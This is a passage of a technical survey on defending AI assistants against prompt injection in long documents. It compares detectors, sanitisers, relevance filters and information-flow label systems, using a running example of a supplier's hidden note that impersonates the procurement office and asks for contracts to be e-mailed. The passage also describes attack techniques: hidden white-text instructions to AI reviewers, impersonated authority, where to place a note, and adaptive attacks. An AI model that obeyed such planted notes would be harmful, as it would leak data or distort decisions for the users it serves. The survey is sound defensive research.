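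Models are often better at spotting a conflict when that is their only task. When the system instruction was to answer only in English and the final request was for French, Gemma-4-31B-IT's compliance fell from 61.7 per cent after one unrelated exchange to zero after eight, yet it detected the conflict almost every time when asked. Having three models review and rewrite their own drafts reduced violations of formatting rules by 81 to 99 per cent. The review increased Gemma's median response time by 48 per cent and led to unnecessary warnings in 14 to 21 per cent of Claude's legitimate cases.

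### When the user wants the document's instructions followed

These methods are all harder to apply when the employee writes, "Request a sample by following the steps in section 4 of B's bid." A model that treats the whole bid as data can't do this, and one that accepts the whole bid as instructions will also accept the note. Kariyappa and Suh argue that no message is inherently an instruction or data. An e-mail asking for a release date is something to report if the user wants a summary, but a request to act on if the user wants the assistant to reply.

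They count an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what a higher-ranking source has authorised, even if no rule forbids it. This catches cases that the literal procedure above misses. The employee has authorised the steps for requesting a sample, so filling in B's form is allowed and attaching 30 contracts is not. But the model has to determine the limits of that authority. If section 4 itself included a request for "current contracts, so that we can match your requirements", the employee would seem to have authorised attaching them.

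ASIDE avoids this question because the application's developer sets each source's role in advance, and it leaves general assistants to future work. A company could instead have the assistant list the steps in section 4 and wait for the employee to approve them. The software would then put only the approved wording in the user turn and keep the rest of the bid as data. This adds a delay, but the employee would see the request for contracts before the assistant acted on it.

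### Whether training can give a guarantee

*The Instruction Hierarchy* cites programmers' solution to SQL injection as a reason for optimism. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls that comparison dangerous. Parameterised queries work because a database already handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training and marking are attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it, and the article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

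The article describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can always trick into using its privileges. It says that marking data can make attacks harder, but advises companies to limit what a successful attack could do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to avoid using a language model for that task.

Developers of trained defences don't claim that their methods guarantee protection, so they disagree with the NCSC less than their comparisons with older software suggest. Guo and colleagues call their training a viable way to improve robustness and suggest going further by training attacker and defender together. Zverev and colleagues come closest to disagreeing with the NCSC. They compare ASIDE to the protection that stops a processor from running code stored in memory reserved for data, and describe it as a path towards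 a principled solution. ASIDE does give the model a distinction that the NCSC article says is missing, because every token arrives with a role that outsiders can't forge. But a processor never runs code from protected memory, whereas an ASIDE model has only learned to respond differently to rotated tokens. The attacks that still succeeded show that this response isn't reliable.

A low failure rate is also weaker protection against an attacker than against accidents. If a model obeyed one injected note in 1,000 and B could try 500 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one would work is

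1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Each improvement in training makes B's task harder, so a company choosing between two otherwise equal models should take the more resistant one. But it should still assume that some version of the note will work, and decide with that in mind what access to give the assistant to the contracts and to outgoing e-mail.

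## Screening long documents for injected instructions

In 2025, journalists revealed that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in the papers they submitted. The instructions, written in white text or very small type, were to give the paper a high rating. A person reading the page would probably overlook them, but software that extracts the text passes them to the model with everything else.

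*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites these reports and measures how well such notes work. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rated 100 papers that ICLR, an AI conference, had rejected in 2024, on a scale from 1 to 9. Without a note, it gave 2 per cent of them an 8 or 9. A plain request for that score raised the share to 85 per cent, and a note written as if from the organisers raised it to 100 per cent.

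A company can use software to screen documents before a model reads them. The software can detect an injected instruction and withhold the whole document, or locate the instruction and remove it. It can also keep only the passages relevant to the question, without looking for an attack.

### How often an impersonated authority succeeds

LongPIBench, published in August 2026, covers four tasks: reviewing a paper, screening a CV, reviewing a change to a program, and summarising an e-mail thread. Each task has 100 long documents, which GPT-5 wrote section by section. Depending on the task, the attacker wants a high rating, a place on the shortlist, approval of the change, or a link in the summary.

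The researchers compared notes that impersonate an authority with five older styles of attack. On GPT-4.1, the most elaborate older style succeeded in 33 per cent of cases on average, while impersonation succeeded in 83 per cent. The gap was widest for CVs, where the rates were 29 and 98 per cent. On the newer GPT-5.6, impersonation succeeded in 61 per cent of cases on average across the four tasks. Without any note, the outcome the attacker wanted still occurred in 8 per cent of cases, because a model sometimes approves a document on its merits.

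Supplier B's note belongs to this type, since B signed it with the name of the company's procurement office. But the 61 per cent is only a rough guide to what the purchasing assistant would do. For GPT models, the benchmark puts the document in the user turn, which developers train models to obey, whereas a bid arrives as tool output. Some attacks still succeeded in a variant that delivered the document as tool output. The benchmark also doesn't cover agents that use tools, and a model that inflates a rating might still refuse to e-mail contracts.

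Tests on artificial documents may exaggerate the danger for some tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the impersonation succeeded on every artificial CV but on only 42 per cent of real ones. The note's position, which B can choose, can also matter. In code review, the impersonation succeeded in 53 per cent of cases when the note was at the beginning of the document and 87 per cent when it was at the end.

### What detectors miss and what they flag by mistake

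Known-answer detection uses a model's vulnerability to injected instructions to detect them. The software gives a separate model a random code, tells it to repeat the code and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document. If the reply doesn't contain the code, something in the document has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel, a version of this method, trains the separate model against attacks optimised to evade detection. Other detectors, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, are classifiers trained on examples. Attention Tracker checks the model's attention for signs of an attack.

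Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on clean documents and on copies with an impersonated authority. The ranges below cover the four tasks.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacked documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection, DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa classifier, embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
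| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

Each of the four detectors in the first two rows gave every document the same verdict, so they provided no information. PIShield is the most usable because it raised no false alarms, but it missed 85 per cent of the attacked e-mail threads.

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures with an older style of attack and different documents, most between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens long. DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every clean document, while Prompt Guard missed 50 to 99 per cent of the attacked ones, depending on the dataset. The two studies are not independent, because Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University worked on both. But he also helped develop DataSentinel and PIShield, so he had no obvious interest in making detectors look bad.

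### False alarms in 1,200 passages

Most of these detectors were built for short texts, but they can check a long document one segment at a time. Liu and colleagues tested this approach, counting a document as suspicious if the detector flagged any segment. With smaller segments, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms, and none achieved a good balance at any segment size.

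Even a very accurate detector would have this problem. Suppose one flags a clean passage by mistake only once in 1,000 times, and the company runs it on all 1,200 passages of the purchasing assistant's material. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Suppose that one such collection in 100 contains an injected instruction and that the detector never misses it. Out of 100 collections, about 70 would raise an alarm, and only one of those would contain a real attack. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent per collection, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 23,000 passages.

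The errors probably aren't independent, because many contracts share a template. If the 1,200 passages consisted of 30 groups of 40 near-identical clauses, and the detector gave every clause in a group the same result, the chance of any false alarm would be 3 per cent. But each false alarm would flag 40 clauses. The average number of clauses wrongly flagged per collection is 1.2 whether or not the errors are independent.

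### Locating and removing the instruction

A detector that flags a bid of 40,000 tokens doesn't show the buyer where the problem is. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, proposed a method to find the injected text, either to remove it or to trace who wrote it. After a detector has flagged a document, the method works in three steps:

1. It compares the vectors of neighbouring words and divides the text where their similarity falls below a threshold. A boundary can fall within a sentence, because an attacker may hide an instruction there.
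2. It uses a version of DataSentinel trained on fragments to find the earliest segment at which the text so far looks attacked. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the remaining text passes. By halving the range each time, it needs about 11 checks to search 1,200 segments once.
3. It looks for material that the attacker supplied along with the instruction, such as a sentence to translate. A small language model estimates how probable the later text is with and without the suspect segments.

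The third step uses the difference

ln P(later text | earlier text) − ln P(later text | earlier text and suspect segments)

A positive result means the suspect segments make the genuine text after them less likely, as an unrelated insertion would. The method removes the segments if the detector also accepts the remaining text.

Jia and colleagues report that PromptLocate was accurate against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade it. On the long documents of Geng and colleagues, it reduced the success of a standard attack to between 0 and 5 per cent, depending on the task. However, it also damaged clean documents. In a test that required matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs, accuracy without an attack fell from 100 to 27 per cent. DataSentinel had flagged every clean document, so PromptLocate searched all of them for text to remove. An average run took more than 12 minutes,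 compared with 10 seconds without the defence.

Geng and colleagues propose PISanitizer, which needs no detector. It gives the document to a separate small model and tells that model to follow any instructions it finds. The model produces a single token, and the software checks which parts of the document received the most attention. An injected instruction that is better at controlling models should receive more attention, so making it more effective should also make it easier to find.

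For each token k of the document, the software calculates

sₖ = max over layers l of (1/H) Σₕ aₖˡʰ

where aₖˡʰ is the attention that the new token gives to token k in layer l and head h, and H is the number of heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. Taking the maximum over layers keeps a strong signal in one layer from disappearing in the average. The software then smooths the scores, groups nearby peaks, and removes the highest group if its top score exceeds 0.01. It repeats the procedure up to five times in case there are several instructions.

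After this cleaning, attacks on six kinds of task succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in at most 4 per cent of cases, and the model's accuracy on clean documents didn't change. On average, the method removed less than one token from a clean document and took about 1.8 seconds. When GPT-4o was used to find and delete injected text instead, a standard attack still succeeded in 24 to 75 per cent of cases.

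Geng and colleagues also designed six attacks to evade their own method, and none succeeded in more than 4 per cent of cases. These results are impressive, but the same team built the defence and chose the attacks. Their experiments didn't include notes falsely attributed to an authority, and LongPIBench didn't include PISanitizer, so its performance against a note like B's is unknown.

The fixed threshold of 0.01, or 1 per cent, could also be too high for longer inputs. In the earlier calculation of diluted attention, the relevant token received only 0.33 per cent of the attention in an input of 600,000 tokens, so the software would leave it in place. The company would have to recalibrate the threshold or clean each document separately.

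PISanitizer also removes legitimate instructions. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, it cut attack success from 48 to 3 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 82 to 71 per cent. In 11 of the 13 cases where it affected the result, it had removed instructions that the task required, such as where to send a payment. If the employee wants to request a sample by following section 4 of B's bid, the method might delete section 4. It would also leave B's false claim about the 12 per cent price cap in place, because that sentence contains no instruction.

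### Keeping only what is relevant to the question

MINE, the November 2026 method by Phan and colleagues, selects passages for their relevance and doesn't try to recognise attacks. It assumes that useful passages resemble the question and one another, whereas an injected instruction is usually about something else. The software splits the text into short spans of at least 50 characters, converts each into a vector, and looks for the set C with the highest score:

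score(C) = −½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4v

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the average direction of the spans in the set, and v is their average squared distance from that direction. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises spread.

Suppose five spans about price caps have s = 0.80 and v = 0.20. Their score is 0.51 − 0.08 = 0.43. If adding an off-topic instruction lowers s to 0.76 and raises v to 0.35, the score falls to 0.43 − 0.14 = 0.29, so the software leaves the instruction out. There are too many possible sets of spans to try them all, so the software gives every span a weight, adjusts all the weights together in 20 steps, and keeps the spans with the highest weights, five from a short text or 40 from a long one.

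Phan and colleagues tested this with five styles of attack on questions about encyclopaedia passages. With Llama-3.1-70B, the attacks' average success rate on short inputs fell from 70.5 per cent without a defence to 0.6 per cent with MINE. Ranking the spans by similarity to the question and keeping the top five, as an ordinary retrieval system would, reduced it to 7.6 per cent. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from discarding most of the text. MINE's additional benefit is still worthwhile, because it also raised the share of correct answers under attack from 84 per cent with plain ranking to 92 per cent. The researchers made this comparison only on short inputs.

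The method suits questions like these, where one sentence or a few consecutive ones contain the answer. It would suit the employee's comparison of three bids less well, because the evidence is spread across many clauses and a filter could discard an exception along with the irrelevant text. Phan and colleagues warn that their way of splitting text assumes normal prose, so price tables may need to be split differently. MINE orders the selected spans by weight, although Laitenberger and colleagues found that retrieved passages work better in their original order. A company could test both orders on its own files.

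### Instructions that stay on topic

A relevance filter selects passages by subject, so it can miss an injected instruction on the same subject as the question. If the employee asks how the bids compare with existing contracts, B's note about attaching the existing contracts is on topic. The penalty for spread doesn't help, because the note's vector may be close to those of the genuine passages.

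Phan and colleagues tested this weakness with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of MINE. They surrounded the instruction with text on the document's subject, arranged the passage so that the splitting step could not separate the instruction from that text, and planted two such passages far apart. The results are for Llama-3.1-70B on long inputs.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers |
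|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after the text | 39.8% | 58.5% |
| MELON, a detector for agents | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector and remover | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| MINE | 23.2% | 65.1% |

MINE's failure rate was only 0.4 per cent against the ordinary attacks on the same documents. It still had the most correct answers, while the two detectors limited successful attacks largely by discarding the evidence along with them. A buyer might prefer MINE for routine questions, but an assistant that can send files should not rely on a filter that a prepared attacker gets past almost a quarter of the time.

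### Whether length helps the attacker

Long documents could help the attacker by giving an injected instruction more text to hide in, or help the defender by making the model less likely to notice the instruction. Phan and colleagues separated length from other factors by creating a short and a long version of each of 694 questions. They took passages from an existing dataset and had GPT-5.4-mini expand the text before and after the answer, without repeating the answer. The long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

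The table shows the average success of the same five styles of attack on Llama-3.1-70B.

| Defence | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the text | 43.1% | 81.4% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51.1% | 80.4% |
| RAGDefender, which filters out suspiciously similar passages | 52.3% | 81.0% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 56.6% | 58.0% |
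| Repeating the user's request after the text | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Length hardly affected attacks on the undefended model, but it made three of the defences useless. The researchers suggest that longer text dilutes the warnings. Repeating the request may have kept working because the repetition comes after the document, whatever its length. The pattern didn't appear in the other two models, where the share of attacks that got past the same three defences changed by less than six percentage points. However, those defences had already failed to stop at least 64 per cent of attacks on these models with short inputs, so there was little protection to lose.

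LongPIBench reports a larger difference. Three defences allowed at most 1 per cent of attacks to succeed on older benchmarks with short inputs. On LongPIBench, 45 per cent of attacks succeeded against PromptLocate, 78 per cent against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign (which trains the model to ignore instructions in data), and 91 per cent against SecInfer, which compares several attempts at an answer. According to the paper, all the benchmarks used the same combined attack, a mixture of older styles. But the LongPIBench figures match the paper's averages for the impersonated-authority attack, which is stronger. The difference could therefore be due to the attack as well as the input length.

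Results from Geng and colleagues support that suspicion. When they used the combined attack on long documents, it succeeded against Meta SecAlign in an average of 23 per cent of cases across six tasks. That is well above the rates on short benchmarks but far below 78 per cent. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the attack.

An experiment in LongPIBench's appendix provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues used the same paper, model and attack throughout but varied how much of the paper the model received.

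| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The last row also needs caution, because it repeats the averages for all four tasks, although the experiment covered only paper review. For paper review alone, the benchmark elsewhere gives 100 per cent with no defence, 56 with PromptLocate and 100 with Meta SecAlign. In both sets of figures, adding harmless text changed little for the undefended model but greatly weakened two defences that had worked well on the abstract. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added text may dilute the defence's signal or change the relative positions of the instructions, but they didn't test either explanation.

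All these tests used inputs of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, not a million. The purchasing assistant's 600,000 tokens are 30 times the upper end of the document lengths Geng and colleagues report, and about 120 times the average in MINE's long dataset. A defence that works at 5,000 tokens may not work in a full window.

### Screening the bids when they arrive

The company can avoid some of these problems by screening each bid when the supplier uploads it, before it joins the other material. This keeps the inputs shorter. It also means that a false alarm occurs once per bid and not with every question. The three bids make up about 240 passages, so a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 passages would raise at least one in a set of clean bids with a probability of

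1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.21

A buyer could read the flagged passage in a minute and record the decision in the bid's trust label. This is safer than deleting the text automatically, because a mistaken deletion might remove a price condition and leave the company comparing an incomplete offer. E-mails and web price lists arrive constantly, so the company might withhold flagged items until somebody needs them.

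Two simple checks would help with attacks like the cases above. The software can compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page to find hidden notes like those in the submitted papers. It can also search for passages in which an outsider appears to speak for one of the company's own departments. The detectors in LongPIBench classify text without information about who supplied it, but the bid portal records that B uploaded this file. Some flagged passages would be harmless, since a bid may quote the procurement office's letter, and B could evade the second check by rewriting the note without naming a department.

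## Restricting actions according to what the model has read

If supplier B's note gets past every filter and the purchasing assistant follows it, a program outside the model can still block the assistant from sending the contracts. The program needs a rule for which actions are safe after the model has read a particular set of documents. Information-flow control provides such rules by attaching labels to data, carrying them through each step, and allowing or blocking actions based on the labels. Researchers devised it for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

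### How labels combine

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give each piece of data a label (R, t). R is the set of people who may read it, and t is its trust level. Labels have an order, from more to less restrictive:

(R′, t′) ≤ (R, t) if R′ ⊆ R and t′ ≤ t

Some pairs have no order. A's contract is open to the purchasing staff and A, and B's bid to the purchasing staff and B, so neither set of readers contains the other. When a model reads two texts together, the result gets the combined label

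(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Only people who may read both texts may read the result, and the result is no more trustworthy than the less trustworthy of the two. The table applies these rules to a context window that fills one document at a time, using the four integrity levels described earlier. The purchasing staff include the few lawyers with purchasing rights.

| Text loaded | Its own label | Label of the window afterwards |
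|---|---|---|
| Company rules | (all employees, 3) | (all employees, 3) |
| Contract with A | (purchasing staff and A, 2) | (purchasing staff, 2) |
| B's bid | (purchasing staff and B, 1) | (purchasing staff, 1) |
| Web price list | (everyone, 0) | (purchasing staff, 0) |
| Restricted contract | (legal team, 2) | (lawyers with purchasing rights, 0) |

The order in which the documents are loaded does not affect the final label, so the program only has to store one label for the whole window. Combining labels never adds a reader or raises the trust level.

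Before each action, the program compares the window's label with the tool's requirements. Suppose an e-mail may go only to people in R, and an e-mail with attachments also requires trust level 2. After reading B's bid, the model tries to send B the contracts. The label is (purchasing staff, 1). The program blocks the e-mail because B isn't in R and because the trust level is below 2. The check doesn't depend on recognising the note, so B can't get around it by rewording the note. The same check would apply to an attack like EchoLeak, where every read permission was correct, provided that the program checked the route by which the data left.

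Some tools read and send data in one step. If a tool fetches a contract and e-mails it, the window's label before the call doesn't yet reflect the contract, so APPA calculates the label that the call would produce and checks that instead. When the tool returns its result, APPA checks the result again before it enters the window, in case it doesn't match the tool's declaration.

### One web page in the window

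Under this rule, everything in the window counts as an influence on everything the model writes afterwards. Suppose the employee asks about delivery times in the bids, but the assistant has also loaded a web price list. Everything it writes from then on has trust level 0, even a sentence copied from the company's rules. If entering an order requires level 2, the assistant can't enter any more orders in that session. If a lawyer with purchasing rights has loaded one restricted contract, the answer may go only to other lawyers with those rights, even though it doesn't use the contract.

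Label creep occurs when outputs accumulate restrictive labels from inputs that did not influence them. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined where open-source programs call a language model and found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs never reached the output. The share is probably much higher when a model reads 40 contracts to answer a question about one clause. Full loading is the worst case, because the window has its most restrictive label before the employee asks the first question.

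### Planning without reading the bids

A company can limit label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-model pattern, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. Suppose the employee writes, "List the delivery times in the three bids and e-mail the list to my manager."

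1. A planning model reads only this request. Its plan is to get the delivery time from each bid, put the answers in a table and e-mail the table to the manager.
2. A reading model reads the bids. It has no tools and can only return an answer.
3. The software stores B's answer under a name such as "time_B". The planning model can use the name in its plan without seeing the answer.
4. The software carries out the plan.

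The note might make the reading model return nonsense, but it can't add a recipient or an attachment, because the planning model never receives the note. The values that the reading model returns are still a risk. If the employee asks the assistant to write to the contact address in B's bid, B chooses the recipient without giving any instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this risk. Its planning model turns the request into a program in which each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that uses these records. For example, the e-mail tool's policy could require that the address come from the company's directory. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, note that such policies can express rules that a simple order of labels can't, but that security then depends on somebody writing every policy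 correctly.

FIDES, a 2025 system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, lets the planning model revise its plan after each tool call. FIDES keeps one label for everything the planning model has read and checks each new call against that label and the labels of the values in the call. To keep the label from becoming too restrictive, it can store an untrusted result under a name and send questions about that result to a separate model. If the planning model has to read the bid itself, the label becomes more restrictive and stays that way.

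SPA, published in August 2026, requires the complete plan in advance and checks it before any tool runs. A plan may contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question the reading model, display something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. For the employee's request, the check would go as follows:

1. The step that fetches B's bid produces a value with trust level 1.
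2. The reading model's answer also gets level 1, because extracting or summarising a text can't make it more trustworthy.
3. If the e-mail tool requires level 2, SPA rejects the whole plan and runs none of it.

SPA doesn't let the planning model retry after a failed check, since repeated attempts could eventually produce a version that passes. It is less strict when displaying results to the user, and hides only the forbidden items.

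### Security and utility on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives an agent simulated tools and 97 tasks in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. In attacked runs, a tool's output contains an injected instruction. Separate checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached their goal.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA in 949 attacked runs in which the attacker knew which tools the task required. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, did the planning and reading.

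| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Plan first, label checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Hidden tool descriptions, no label checks | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Hidden tool descriptions, label checks | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

Without label checks, only four attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. The checks stopped those four attacks but also reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They ended about 53 per cent of the runs, typically because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required more trusted input.

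The last two rows deal with a different threat, a malicious tool whose description misleads the planning model. In this mode, the planning model never receives the descriptions. It plans with imaginary tools based on the request, and the software then looks for real ones that match. About three-quarters of these runs failed because the software found no match.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its label checks on, Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning CaMeL's checks on halved the number of tasks it completed. Attackers succeeded against Randori in two of 1,296 runs, or 0.15 per cent. They describe the AgentDojo results reported by the developers of CaMeL and FIDES as strong.

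These attack rates may be low partly because the test is easy. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their own evaluation because leading models now resist its injected instructions without any defence. They also object that its tasks end soon after the agent reads something, so they can't be used to test whether an agent is still useful after its label becomes more restrictive.

### Continuing after a refusal

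The lost tasks are the main objection to strict label checks. APPA tries to recover them by offering the agent permitted ways to continue when it blocks a call. One is to do the risky reading in a separate branch. For the purchasing assistant, this would work as follows:

1. Before opening B's bid, the assistant lists the fields it needs, such as a delivery time from 1 to 365 days and a price cap from 0 to 100 per cent. It can't ask for free text.
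2. The branch starts with a copy of the assistant's window and its label. It couldn't safely start with a clean label, because the copy may already contain secrets.
3. The branch reads the bid, including the note. Only the branch's label becomes more restrictive.
4. A program checks that the answers fit the listed fields and passes them to the main window. The system then discards the branch's text.

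The note can't pass through a field for the number of days. But a branch that followed the note could return a false number or encode a secret in the number, since a choice among 365 values can carry about 8.5 bits. The answers therefore stay untrusted unless the company has decided in advance to trust this kind of answer. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an e-mail.

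A person, a fixed rule or another model can also let the system continue by approving a single call, such as one exact e-mail, within limits the company has set. The approval applies only to that call and doesn't change the window's label.

Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two sets of policies based on FIDES. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks covering memory poisoning, hijacked agents and data theft. Bench-Corp has 20 longer office tasks, some of which require several approvals or a fixed order of steps. The ranges cover three models and two sets of instructions, one of which encouraged the models to follow instructions in the documents.

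| System | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | Attack success | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| FIDES policies, label checks only | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES policies with hidden values and a reading model | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |

On Bench-Corp, unprotected agents completed 90 to 92.5 per cent of the tasks, so APPA's protection reduced utility only slightly. In a test with one model, utility fell to 56.5 per cent without branches and to 35 per cent without the suggested ways to continue. This is good evidence that these features restore much of the utility lost to the protection.

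The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both sets of FIDES policies, and neither set included the rules about recipients, approvals and order that Bench-Corp tests. Another team might have written better policies. APPA blocked every attack in 1,320 runs, but those runs repeated only 44 task designs.

### Text that acts in a later session

Memory poisoning means planting text in an assistant's stored memory to influence what the assistant does in a later session. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that, on Monday, reads an invoice containing an attacker's account number and keeps the details. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

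If the planning model reads the stored text on Tuesday, an instruction in the invoice can change the plan. If the model arranges the payment without reading the text, the plan is correct, but the money still goes to the attacker, whose account number a filter for instructions would not flag.

SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. When planning a later request, the model sees only the description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice", which it wrote before the agent opened the invoice. A later plan can retrieve the value, but the value keeps its original label. If payments require trust level 2 and the invoice has level 1, the check rejects a payment that uses the invoice's details, whether the payment is part of the original request or a later one.

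This also blocks legitimate payments. B's bid may be the only document with B's account number, and it has trust level 1 even if B is honest. Somebody has to confirm the account number, for example by calling B on a phone number the company already had, and then raise the trust level of that one value. Girrens and Wang suggest such limited increases as future work.

The memory test divided each AgentDojo task into two to five requests. Without label checks, SPA completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks, and 0.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With the checks, it completed 35.3 per cent of the tasks, and 0.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. AgentDojo also counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plans. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, later plans retrieved it 95.4 per cent of the time without label checks and 89.9 per cent with them, so hiding the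 values rarely prevented their use.

Letting the planning model read the stored values raised attack success only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Girrens and Wang warn that the attack was designed to work immediately and is a weak test of delayed attacks, so the small increase doesn't show that this access is safe.

AgentThreatBench tests memory more directly. With ordinary instructions, the three models completed all 150 runs of the memory tasks under the simpler FIDES policies, but only 71 under APPA. However, the simpler policies didn't check what went from memory to the user. When the instructions encouraged the models to follow embedded text, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded under those policies and none succeeded under APPA. A company might accept fewer completed tasks to prevent leaks like the one caused by ChatGPT's memory flaw, which sent later conversations to an attacker.

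### Measuring influence inside the window

If a program could identify which documents influenced an answer, it could ignore the labels of the others. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues try to measure this influence in *GIF* (2026). They add a little random noise to the embeddings of a passage, such as B's note, and ask how much the next token would reveal about the noise, which is nothing if the passage has no influence on the token.

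The exact quantity is too expensive to calculate, so they use the approximation

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

where I is the identity matrix and τ sets the amount of noise. J describes how the model's internal state changes with the passage's embeddings, W turns that state into a score for each possible token, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ turns changes in the scores into changes in the tokens' probabilities p. In one example, a CV contained an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

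The team proved that, as the noise approaches zero, GIF can underestimate the true quantity by at most a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly near the actual input. The proof covers only tiny changes to a passage, whereas the company wants to know what the model would have written without B's note.

Štorek and colleagues tested on AgentDojo how well the share of injected text among the highest-ranked tokens distinguished successful attacks from other runs. The average score across six models was 0.75 with five tokens and 0.91 with fifty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GIF also identified an attack that AgentDojo had counted as a failure, in which the agent e-mailed the attacker's address but didn't include the requested message. GIF attributed 31 per cent of the influence on the address to the injected text.

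An influential passage isn't always harmful, so the system shows the one to three most influential passages to a second model, which allows or blocks the action. Across the tests, this worked 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as showing that model the complete record. Showing only one passage used 63 to 73 per cent fewer tokens on the two injection benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues found that this method can miss influences when the model is confident. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, every entry in F is p(1 − p) or its negative. The size of each entry falls from 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely to 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. If B's false price cap makes the model certain that B is cheaper, GIF may therefore show that the false claim had hardly any influence. When the researchers set GIF's threshold to miss 5 per cent of real influences overall,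 all the misses occurred in the most confident fifth of the outputs, where GIF missed 27.4 per cent of real influences.

Their own method, Sightline, published in November 2026, uses attention. In one attention calculation, a small change at token s can change the result at token t by at most

aₜₛ · cₜₛ

per unit of change, where aₜₛ is the attention weight and cₜₛ depends on the model and the input. A token with no attention therefore has no direct influence there. But a transformer gives every token it can attend to at least a little attention, and Xu and colleagues proved that even a passage with very little can determine the answer. A passage can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold on other examples so as to miss, for instance, 1 per cent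 of real influences.

On four models, Sightline missed about 1 per cent and removed 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the unnecessary labels, compared with 22.4 to 37.7 per cent for the best competing method on each model. Analysing a call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. For closed models, whose attention is not accessible, Sightline can run the recorded text through an open model with similar accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on 120 recorded steps of an agent under attack on AgentDojo. It removed half of the label creep and missed 3.9 per cent of real influences, against a target of 5 per cent. A FIDES-style rule using Sightline's labels blocked all 34 actions that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but if each attack independently had an 8 per cent chance of getting through, the rule would still block all 34 about one time in 17.

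The 1 per cent is also an average, and it assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. B's note may not resemble them, since B can choose its wording to look unused. Even with ordinary documents, the misses add up. If 20 answers a day each had one real influence from an outsider, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing at least one would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

A system could reasonably use Sightline to decide which colleagues may see a routine summary, but keep the full labels for when the assistant is about to e-mail a contract.

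### What the proofs cover

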